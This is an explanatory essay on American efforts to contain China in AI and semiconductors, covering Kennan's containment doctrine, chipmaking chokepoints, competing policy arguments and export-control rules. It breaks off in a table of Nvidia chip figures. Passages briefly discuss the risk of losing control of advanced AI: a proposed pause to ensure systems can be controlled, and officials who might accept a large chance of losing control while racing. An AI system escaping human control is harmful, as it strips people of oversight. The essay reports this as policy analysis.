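# Containment of China in AI and Semiconductors

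## What containment meant and how AI chips are made

Containment is a strategy of limiting a rival's power over the long term without war, in the expectation that time favours one's own side. The United States followed versions of it against the Soviet Union from 1947 until the Soviet state dissolved in 1991. Since October 2022, American governments have applied a similar logic to China and artificial intelligence (AI). They restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, press allies to do the same, and encourage companies to build data centres and chip factories in the United States. American officials mostly avoid the word containment, but Xi Jinping, China's leader, used it in March 2023 to accuse Western countries of holding China down.

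Chips are the target because modern AI needs enormous numbers of them and only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or places friendly to it, can make the best ones. The people who shaped the Cold War idea of containment disagreed about what it meant, so whether it fits this case depends partly on which meaning is used.

### Kennan's argument

In February 1946 George Kennan, second in rank at the American embassy in Moscow, was ill in bed when the Treasury asked why the Soviets were rejecting the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. *Remembering George Kennan* (Leffler, 2006) describes how Kennan, who felt that his superiors had ignored him for eighteen months, decided to answer a much larger question.

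His reply became known as the Long Telegram. In the text published by the National Security Archive, Kennan argued that Soviet leaders thought a permanent settlement with the United States was impossible, and that only force would change their minds. He wrote that they had no fixed plan, took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. He also considered them much the weaker side. An opponent with enough strength and a clear willingness to use it would therefore seldom have to fight. This contradicted the policy of the day, which assumed that economic and diplomatic rewards could improve Soviet behaviour, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* explains.

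The policy got its name seventeen months later in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), an article signed only "X". Kennan called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". Communist doctrine held that capitalism would collapse anyway, so he argued that the Kremlin had no timetable. It could back away from an obstacle without feeling beaten, but it would keep probing elsewhere. The West therefore had to meet Soviet pressure wherever it shifted, for years, while staying calm and letting Moscow retreat without humiliation.

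The more original half of Kennan's article considers what would happen inside the Soviet Union if the West contained it for ten to fifteen years. The population was exhausted, and the economy was lopsided, with heavy metallurgy but no real highway network. The state had changed leaders only once, at Lenin's death, and Stalin had taken twelve years to consolidate his position, with millions dying in the process. Kennan thought that sustained frustration would aggravate these weaknesses until it produced "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power", though he admitted that he could not prove it.

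The argument therefore assumes that the rival is cautious enough to yield to resistance rather than go to war, and that its system has faults that grow with time. If those faults don't grow, containment only postpones the contest. Kennan added that the United States had to manage its own affairs well, since every visible failure at home would encourage Moscow.

Leffler finds serious gaps in Kennan's argument. Kennan treated Soviet insecurity as neurosis, although World War II had killed 27 million Soviet citizens and Stalin talked constantly about a German revival. Kennan also did not specify which parts of the world mattered enough to defend, so very different policies could be called containment.

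### From selected strongpoints to a whole perimeter

Kennan filled the gap after he took charge of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in 1947. As Leffler describes it, Kennan saw four centres of power besides the United States: the British Isles, Germany and the rest of Europe, Japan, and Russia. He thought American security required keeping the first three out of Moscow's hands, and that few other places mattered for their own sake. He most feared a combination of German technical skill with Russian natural resources, which is about as close as he came to a modern argument about technology. He believed that Stalin hoped to win Western Europe through local communist parties, without an invasion, so Kennan put economic recovery ahead of arms. He helped to design the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and told colleagues not to dwell on Mao's victory in China.

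By early 1950, when Kennan resigned, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. His successor, Paul Nitze, oversaw *NSC 68*, a seventy-page National Security Council strategy paper that reached President Truman that April. *NSC 68* kept Kennan's goal of a Soviet government that behaves by generally accepted international standards, and still favoured leaving room for negotiation. But it changed the means, arguing that containment without superior military strength was "no more than a policy of bluff". It cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviet stock of atomic bombs would grow from between 10 and 20 in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. *NSC 68* also argued that the United States could afford a military build-up. The American economy was about four times the size of the Soviet one and had idle capacity, while Soviet industry was running near its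 limit. The United States spent 6 to 7 per cent of its output on defence, compared with 13.8 per cent for the Soviet Union.

NSC-68 also expanded where containment applied. It declared that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere" (reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*), which implies that no country is too minor to defend.

Truman at first withheld his approval. Cornell University Press' *NSC-68* recounts that after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, he signed off on the paper and tripled the defence budget for the following fiscal year. In December he approved a four-year build-up and proclaimed a national emergency, according to a documentary history on GovInfo, the American government's document service. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials into a decision. SCSP, a Washington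 think tank that studies technological competition with China, still uses the precedent and quotes Acheson's remark in one of its own reports.

Scholars still describe these differences using terms from the historian John Lewis Gaddis's book *Strategies of Containment* (1982). One of his distinctions is between a strongpoint defence, which protects a few places of real industrial or military value, as Kennan proposed, and a perimeter defence, which protects the entire line, as Nitze proposed.

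The other distinction, which Gaddis restates in an essay for the Hoover Institution, concerns how to resist. In asymmetrical containment, a state chooses when, where and how to answer its rival. Kennan met a political challenge in Europe with economic aid, and President Eisenhower threatened to meet limited aggression with nuclear weapons, alliances or covert action. In symmetrical containment, a state answers wherever the rival acts and at the same level of force. Asymmetry costs less and lets the state keep the initiative, but a place that looked peripheral can suddenly matter, as South Korea did, and the state may have to choose between escalating and doing nothing. Symmetry avoids that problem but can let the rival set the extent of the conflict, as Hanoi did in Vietnam when the United States would neither escalate fully nor leave.

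Kennan disowned the militarised version of containment, saying in 1967 that by counter-force he had meant "the political containment of a political threat". The encyclopedia article *Containment*, in American Foreign Relations, reports that some scholars consider this explanation disingenuous, because Kennan was a careful stylist and had picked an obviously military metaphor. Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, argues that the policy had military implications from the start. The record supports Kennan in part. Leffler shows that in 1948 he asked for forces that could strike quickly far from American shores, but as a backdrop to diplomacy, and he later opposed building the hydrogen bomb. He also wanted to use strength to bargain, and pushed for talks on a united, neutral Germany in exchange for a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. In the National Security Archive's *Interview of George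 Kennan* (1996), he still thought that the chances of an agreement with Stalin after the Berlin blockade had been good and that Washington should have tested them.

In Gaddis's terms, chip controls are closer to Kennan's design than to Nitze's, because they concentrate on one industry where the United States and its friends are strong rather than trying to match China's every ship and port. Gaddis thinks the principles of a grand strategy can apply elsewhere, but that copying the strategy itself is a substitute for thought. He also notes that the Soviet Union helped its opponents by being both brutal and incompetent. A strategy like Kennan's depends on strongpoints, and the chip industry has some remarkable ones.

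### Following one chip from design to data centre

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the computer works through a huge quantity of text or other data, measures the model's errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Using the trained model is called inference. Both training and inference need processing power, called compute, which specialised AI chips in data centres supply.

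The quantities follow a rough rule. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of data, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 H100s would finish the training run in about 17 days, and 1,000 would need almost six months. Inference takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

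Companies in at least six countries help make such a chip. A chokepoint is a step in that process with so few suppliers that their governments can cut others off from it.

| Step | Dominant suppliers | Main Chinese alternatives | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; also AMD, Google with Broadcom (United States) | Huawei | Partly |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Empyrean | Yes |
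| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | None on the market | Yes, the tightest |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC | Yes, for the most advanced tools |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung and Intel well behind | SMIC | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | CXMT | Yes |
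| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu | Yes, mainly through limited capacity |
| Servers and data centres | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | Inspur, Alibaba, Tencent | No |

The H100 starts as a design by Nvidia, which owns no factory. The chip has 80 billion transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so engineers describe what the circuits should do and design software turns the description into a physical layout. Most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Customers may therefore stay with Nvidia even when a competing chip has equal specifications, because switching would mean rewriting their code.

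TSMC then copies the design onto masks, plates that work somewhat like photographic negatives. A lithography machine projects the pattern of each mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths print finer features, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for older deep-ultraviolet machines. To produce EUV light, ASML's machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. ASML needed decades to make this reliable, and no other company sells an EUV machine. A factory without one can get comparable patterns by exposing the same layer several times with deep-ultraviolet light, but each extra pass takes more time and adds defects.

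Lithography is one stage in a repeated cycle. The factory, or fab, deposits a film of material on a wafer, prints a pattern, etches it, polishes the surface and inspects it, then starts again. Each wafer takes about three months. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so a standard wafer holds only about sixty. Some come out flawed, so Nvidia designs the chip with 144 processing blocks and sells it with 132 switched on. The share of usable chips, called the yield, depends heavily on know-how that a fab gains by producing at high volume, so a competitor with the same machines would not immediately match its results. TSMC makes almost all leading-edge AI chips, meaning those made with the most advanced process in volume production.

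A processor also has to receive data fast enough to stay busy. To generate one token, an AI chip typically reads all the model parameters in its memory. The H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so one full pass takes roughly 24 milliseconds. If the model fills the memory, a single user can get no more than about 40 tokens a second, however fast the chip computes. Operators get around this by serving many users with each pass. Ordinary memory would be many times slower. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reaches these speeds because its makers stack thin memory chips, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack and place it right beside the processor.

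In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. In 2023 a shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's AI chip shipments more than any shortage of wafers did. The technique is probably easier to reproduce than EUV lithography, so this chokepoint may not last as long.

Manufacturers then build the chips into servers, usually eight H100s to a machine, and data-centre operators wire thousands of servers into one system. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 needs around 150 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is comparable to the demand of a small city. Many countries, including China, can build and power such a data centre, but they cannot easily get the chips to fill it. Customers can also rent compute over the internet from a data centre abroad, without any chip crossing a border.

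### The parts of an AI containment strategy

Denial is the part of containment that keeps chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing and know-how from China. Withholding finished chips limits the compute China can add in the same year, while withholding lithography machines and other tools limits its ability to make its own replacements, an effect that takes years to show.

Washington cannot enforce containment alone. It has direct authority over Nvidia and the American toolmakers, but ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and SK Hynix answer first to other governments, and they lose sales when they comply with the restrictions. Washington therefore also has to work to keep its allies together, as it did in CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to communist states during the Cold War.

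The remaining part is to build at home. The aim is a lead, meaning the time between one side building its best AI systems and the other side building equal ones. Denial only slows the other side, so the lead also depends on how fast the United States adds its own data centres, electricity and chips. Kennan would have recognised this priority, since he spent far more effort on rebuilding Western Europe and Japan than on depriving Russia of anything. But most chips in American data centres still come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own, and new fabs in the United States are meant to reduce that dependence.

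## The argument for containing China in AI

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before Washington imposed its first broad restrictions on chip sales to China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking in public. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

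Sullivan did not say what the lead would eventually achieve. Other writers have tried to, and their case comes down to four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
2. Compute decides who has the most advanced AI.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of compute.
4. The leading side can turn its lead into a lasting advantage before the other side catches up.

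The premise about supply has the best support. Beyond the chokepoints in chipmaking, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. The other three premises are largely predictions, so people who agree about today's facts can still disagree about the policy.

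None of the four mentions democracy. A planner in Beijing could believe that AI will determine which countries hold power and that compute will determine which lead in AI, and conclude that China must end American control of chips as soon as it can. The case for an American lead also depends on the judgement that the Chinese government would do more harm with such power than the American government would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defends that judgement in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that autocrats still need people to carry out repression, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove this limit. China worries him most because it combines the world's second-strongest AI industry with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs. He also lists democratic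 governments and AI companies as possible abusers of AI, and admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

### How AI could decide who is powerful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

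Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, to compress a century of military research into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, two or three years would bring 20 to 30 years of progress. A country that far ahead could do to its rival what the coalition did to Iraq. He thinks it could even disarm a nuclear power, with better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers. Amodei is less certain of this but would not rely on nuclear deterrence holding.

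In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance lets a state overpower others but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact, so the state could win a conventional war but would still have to fear a cornered opponent. Only a strategic monopoly, which would also overcome that deterrent, would end the contest, and it requires several technologies to work almost perfectly the first time anyone uses them in earnest.

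The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the work of producing and deploying new weapons. The coalition already had its weapons and had trained soldiers to use them. A superintelligent system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and deploy it in large numbers. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow this process, but argues that robots would speed up production too. That may be right, but his argument then depends on two large predictions instead of one.

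Leading-edge chips matter less for today's weapons than the debate suggests. In *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024), the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, cites research showing that makers of tanks, missiles and drones prefer reliable chips from older production lines. Cyberattacks are the best current evidence for the military premise, since a hacking program doesn't need a factory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed AI could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He has an obvious interest in making his products seem important, though a company gains little from advertising that its products are dangerous.

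The economic half of the premise needs fewer bold assumptions, because it would hold to some degree even if AI never became superintelligent. If AI agents can do the work of employees, a country can turn money into labour by buying chips. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that national power would depend on both how good a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

How much AI matters therefore depends on how capable it becomes. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point in *The AI Balance of Power*. He reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with more compute and data, and that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years.

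### How much compute decides

Proponents focus on compute partly because it matters and partly because governments can control it. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and trace, whereas someone can share a better training method abroad over the phone. As evidence that compute matters, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. The pattern has held across fifteen orders of magnitude, from the smallest models to the largest.

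A relationship that holds across a 10¹⁵-fold range of compute shows that a country with almost no compute will have poor AI. But a tenfold difference is only one of the fifteen tenfold steps in that range, so the relationship doesn't show that a country with a third or a tenth of its rival's compute will be decisively behind.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025. But he argued that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one company to match the best American model, not how many chips each country has in total. The largest American training clusters at the time had around 100,000 chips, and Harithas thought China could already assemble that many.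 He expected chip restrictions to become decisive later, perhaps around 2030, when a single model might need millions.

Harithas's timetable is in tension with Amodei's. Amodei wants to deny China chips because he thinks the critical period for building powerful AI will fall within the next several years, while China is still several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. If Harithas is right that China can keep up at first by pooling the chips it has, the restrictions might have their greatest effect after that period. Amodei has a partial answer, which is that chips are needed to run AI as well as to train it. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the number of geniuses a country can run depends on its total stock of chips.

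Aschenbrenner calls the chip controls "incredibly prescient", yet of all the proponents he is the most doubtful that they will hold China back. China could already make chips with features described as 7 nanometres, he wrote in 2024, and that was good enough for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. He estimated that Huawei's equivalent delivered only two to three times less performance for the money. Nor would expensive manufacturing necessarily make data centres unaffordable. By his figures, making the processor, memory and packaging accounts for less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for at most 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If those manufacturing costs tripled and nothing else changed, the data centre's cost would rise by at most

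2 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.24,

or about a quarter. This assumes that China can make as many chips as it is willing to pay for, which Aschenbrenner himself called a critical open question.

He thought electricity would limit the biggest training clusters more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. American companies led in this research, but he thought their security was so weak that China could steal the results. So his first recommendation was to lock down the AI companies.

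Hendrycks and colleagues think trying to keep the underlying research secret from China would backfire. Keeping out the world's best intelligence services could take years of extreme effort, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Removing these researchers would send much of that talent abroad. Two of the most prominent strategies for keeping an American lead therefore differ on whether Washington should try to keep this research secret.

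### Turning a lead into something that lasts

The usual reason for thinking that a lead could become permanent is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose country A automates this work six months before country B, and its research then runs ten times as fast, a speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration. By the time B reaches the same point, A will have made

10 × 6 months = 60 months

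of progress at the old pace. A six-month lead would be worth five years.

But B then gets the same speed-up. If it follows the same path, it will reach every later milestone six months after A. A's lead is still six months, even though the gap in capability has grown enormously. If progress eventually levels off, B catches up. Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader pulls further away. For that to happen, A has to use those six months to do more than research, such as building far more compute than B, preventing B from automating its own research, or extracting an agreement.

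Aschenbrenner favors an agreement with China, which the United States would offer once it was clear that it would win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option.

His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which Washington offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on weapons. The precedent is weaker than he suggests. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognised them as nuclear powers. Washington negotiated it with Moscow after losing the monopoly, so the treaty is better evidence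 that rivals can agree when neither has won. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that China would wait for an American victory, and expect it to sabotage the American project first.

A lead could also give developers time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner thinks that they may need to pause for, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country could pause that long and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. This is perhaps the most attractive argument for a lead, since it appeals to people who don't care who wins. The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would instead accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton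 set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's version of the argument doesn't depend on a decisive moment, or even on superintelligence. The institute accepts that China may succeed in the end, but sees the restrictions as useful because they give the United States time to rebuild its chip industry, form a coalition of technology suppliers and strengthen Taiwan's defences.

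### What the proponents recommend

By 2026 Sullivan, now at Harvard, had a broader programme than he had set out in office. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he argues that the United States pursued inventions while China pursued production, scale and control of inputs that everyone else needs, such as processed rare earths and batteries. He says Americans wrongly saw China as a few steps behind in the same race. He still wants strict controls on advanced chips, which he calls one of the most decisive advantages of the United States and its allies, but these controls are now a small part of his plan.

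| Proponent | Main recommendations | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, 2022 | Fund research and factories, attract scientists, restrict advanced chips, work with allies | The largest possible lead, with no stated end |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Secure AI companies against theft, build the biggest clusters in the United States, involve the military | A decisive win, then a deal with China |
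| Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024 | Control the most sensitive technologies strictly, and settle new controls with allies in a regular dialogue | A slower China and time to rebuild |
| CSIS | Judge controls by whether one Chinese company can gather enough compute, and prepare for unconventional Chinese methods | A long industrial contest, still open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Track AI chips and keep them from terrorists and rogue states, make chips and drones at home | A standoff between superpowers, leading to inspections |
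| Amodei, 2026 | Sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and give democracies AI for defence within limits | A democratic coalition able to contain autocracies |
| Sullivan, 2026 | Keep chip controls, rebuild manufacturing, modernise the military, spread American technology, cooperate on shared dangers | A contest without an end |

Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call his coalition the "entente", according to a LessWrong post by the physicist Max Tegmark, who criticises the idea.

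Hendrycks and colleagues belong in the table only with a qualification, because their overall design assumes that China keeps a powerful AI industry. Their non-proliferation plan would require sellers to obtain a licence for each high-end chip and report its location, and chips would disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country. But the plan targets terrorists and small pariah states. They want Washington to encourage China to guard its own chips in the same way, much as it once helped Russia secure loose uranium, and they reject an attempt by either superpower to monopolise advanced AI. Their proposals for domestic chip factories would fit into any containment strategy.

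The most important disagreement is over whether the contest will end. Aschenbrenner expects a winner, and Amodei at least expects a few years to matter far more than those after them. Sullivan wrote in 2026 that the contest "has no end date" and that leading China on some measure would count as failure if Americans were no safer or better off.

The value of chip controls depends on how long the contest with China lasts. Suppose that they hold China back for five years but also push it to build a complete chip industry of its own. If the next five years decide the contest, the controls are well worth it. If the contest lasts for fifty, the United States may have given up a source of leverage in exchange for a temporary delay. Sullivan denies that the controls caused China's push, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national priority before anyone considered the controls. That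 is true of the government's aims, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies would have bought as many inferior domestic chips if they could have bought Nvidia's.

### Does the race have a finish?

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan called "Winning the AI Race". Kahl objects that there is no single race to win. Countries compete to build the best models, to control chips and data centres, to have others adopt their technology and standards, and to put AI into robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote earlier with Jim Mitre, lists five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. He expects the United States to keep leading in advanced AI services while China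 spreads cheaper, slightly less capable systems around the world and builds AI into machines, an outcome he calls asymmetric bipolarity.

Kahl considers compute the most significant American advantage, and he does not conclude that chip controls are pointless. He thinks President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made a divided outcome more likely. His argument counts against the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but he still sees value in being ahead.

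In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that the AI contest between the United States and China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and the China analyst Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race between the two countries. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, accepts that AI is important but doubts that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he says the United States should build more power, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, because otherwise China might do better once compute stops being the main constraint.

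Some critics also ask who benefits from the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of a wider campaign by AI companies that benefit from the idea. The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to Amodei as well, since chip controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But companies' interests can't settle much about whether the argument is right. Nvidia has just as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion, and later that year Wang himself co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for monopoly.

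The substantive reply to Kahl is that his races are separate only while AI remains a tool. A system that could do research in every field would improve robots, factories and weapons at once, and the country that had it could pull ahead in all of them. Kahl's account fits today's AI well. He finds that the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally on many practical tasks, such as translation and routine programming. Aschenbrenner is describing machines that did not exist when he wrote. Both could be right, Kahl about this decade's competition so far and Aschenbrenner about what comes later, which makes it hard to set policy now.

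### Invention or adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues against the emphasis on being first. He holds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies widely through their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States did better at spreading machine tools and mass production, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. On this view, a country could build the best AI models and still lose ground to one whose factories, hospitals and offices made better use of good but less advanced models.

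Sullivan accepts much of this. He cites Ding's point that inventions raise productivity only when people adopt them throughout the economy, and adds that the Soviet Union failed to spread its inventions this way.

If Ding is right, the premise that the most advanced AI decides power is doubtful, but chip controls would still be of some use. Running AI for millions of users takes a great deal of compute, so a shortage of chips also slows adoption. Ding's cases are also limited as evidence, because a steam engine could not design a better steam engine or teach people how to use one. If AI can do both, invention and adoption may stop being separate stages. However, people have called many earlier technologies unprecedented, and hospitals and offices have reliably taken longer to change than inventors hoped.

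In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the American government, tried to work out which policy suits which future. They posed three questions, each with two possible answers, which together produce eight futures. The questions are whether AI will continue to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether others can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate later.

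In Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios, the value of chip controls depends at least as much on how hard it is to copy American models as on whether superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten the controls as far as officials can enforce them. If superintelligence is possible but China can steal or imitate American models, the controls only delay it, and if China has a viable supply of its own chips, they become "essentially useless". If AI progress levels off and copying is easy, the controls help little and might even hinder the spread of American systems abroad. Governments can make copying harder through better security and tighter controls.

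Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to plan for the future they think most likely while protecting themselves against the most dangerous ones. This is the strongest basis for containment, because the four premises no longer all have to be probably true. Someone who puts the chance of a decisive finish at 10 per cent could still support chip controls as insurance. But how far the controls should go depends on their drawbacks, and anyone who reasons this way must also take seriously a small chance that the controls help cause a war.

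### Whether containment is the right word

AFP's *Xi condemns US-led 'suppression of China'* (2023), citing state media, reported that in March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese leaders rarely criticise Washington by name, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, followed the next day with a longer attack. American officials rejected the charge. President Biden said in Hanoi that September that he did not want to contain China.

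Supporters of the restrictions who are outside government use the language of containment more openly than officials do. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the policy "tech containment". Amodei writes that a coalition of democracies with the strongest AI could "contain" autocracies, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their framework echoes the Cold War combination of deterrence, non-proliferation and containment.

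The means are close enough to Kennan's strongpoints to justify the word "containment". In his 2022 speech, Sullivan went beyond defence and described export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries and wear down their capabilities over time. He pointed to Russia, which he said had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment.

Kennan hoped containment would mellow or break up the Soviet system, but hardly anyone argues that chip controls will do the same to the Chinese one. Sullivan wrote in 2026 that neither country will disappear and that each will have to learn to live alongside the other. He also warned Americans against assuming that the Chinese system is too rigid to innovate, whereas Kennan relied on the Soviet system decaying from within. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would even guarantee that Washington leaves the Chinese government alone. Amodei comes closest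 to Kennan's hope. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and he raises the possibility that people will come to see autocracy as unacceptable in a world with powerful AI.

Kennan also believed that time favoured his side, so he could be patient. Most supporters of chip controls are in a hurry. The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes of a limited window, and Amodei of a critical period. They are trying to gain time through the restrictions because they fear that time would otherwise favour China.

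These distinctions may not matter much to officials in Beijing, who have to judge what Washington does. Since 2022, Washington's stated aim has been the largest possible lead in the most important technology of the period. That aim has no upper limit, so no level of Chinese weakness would satisfy it. A Chinese planner could believe every American assurance about coexistence and still prepare for permanent restrictions.

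## How the United States restricts chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American chip controls into the Export Administration Regulations, a rulebook for goods with both civilian and military uses. Most exports need no licence, but some do, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The regulations still apply after an item leaves the United States. A company in Singapore may need an American licence to send an Nvidia chip on to China, or to transfer it to another company in Singapore.

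A company that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Reviewers consider the application under a presumption of approval, under a presumption of denial, or case by case. This standard can matter as much as the list of restricted items. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, production for China may not displace production for American buyers, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips must also pass testing in the United States before export.

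BIS investigates suspected violations and can fine companies or cut them off from American exports. The Justice Department prosecutes deliberate violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison. But sellers do most of the checking. They can break the rules without being certain where a chip will end up, because being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

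### Finished chips and the 4,800 threshold

The first broad rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that reached two thresholds. One was for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, 600 gigabytes a second. The other was for processing, which BIS set at 4,800 on a measure now known as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation.

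For the H100, this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster at lower precision. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. Since 1,979 × 8 gives practically the same score, a manufacturer gains nothing by choosing which speed to report.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chip area | TPP per square millimetre |
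|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
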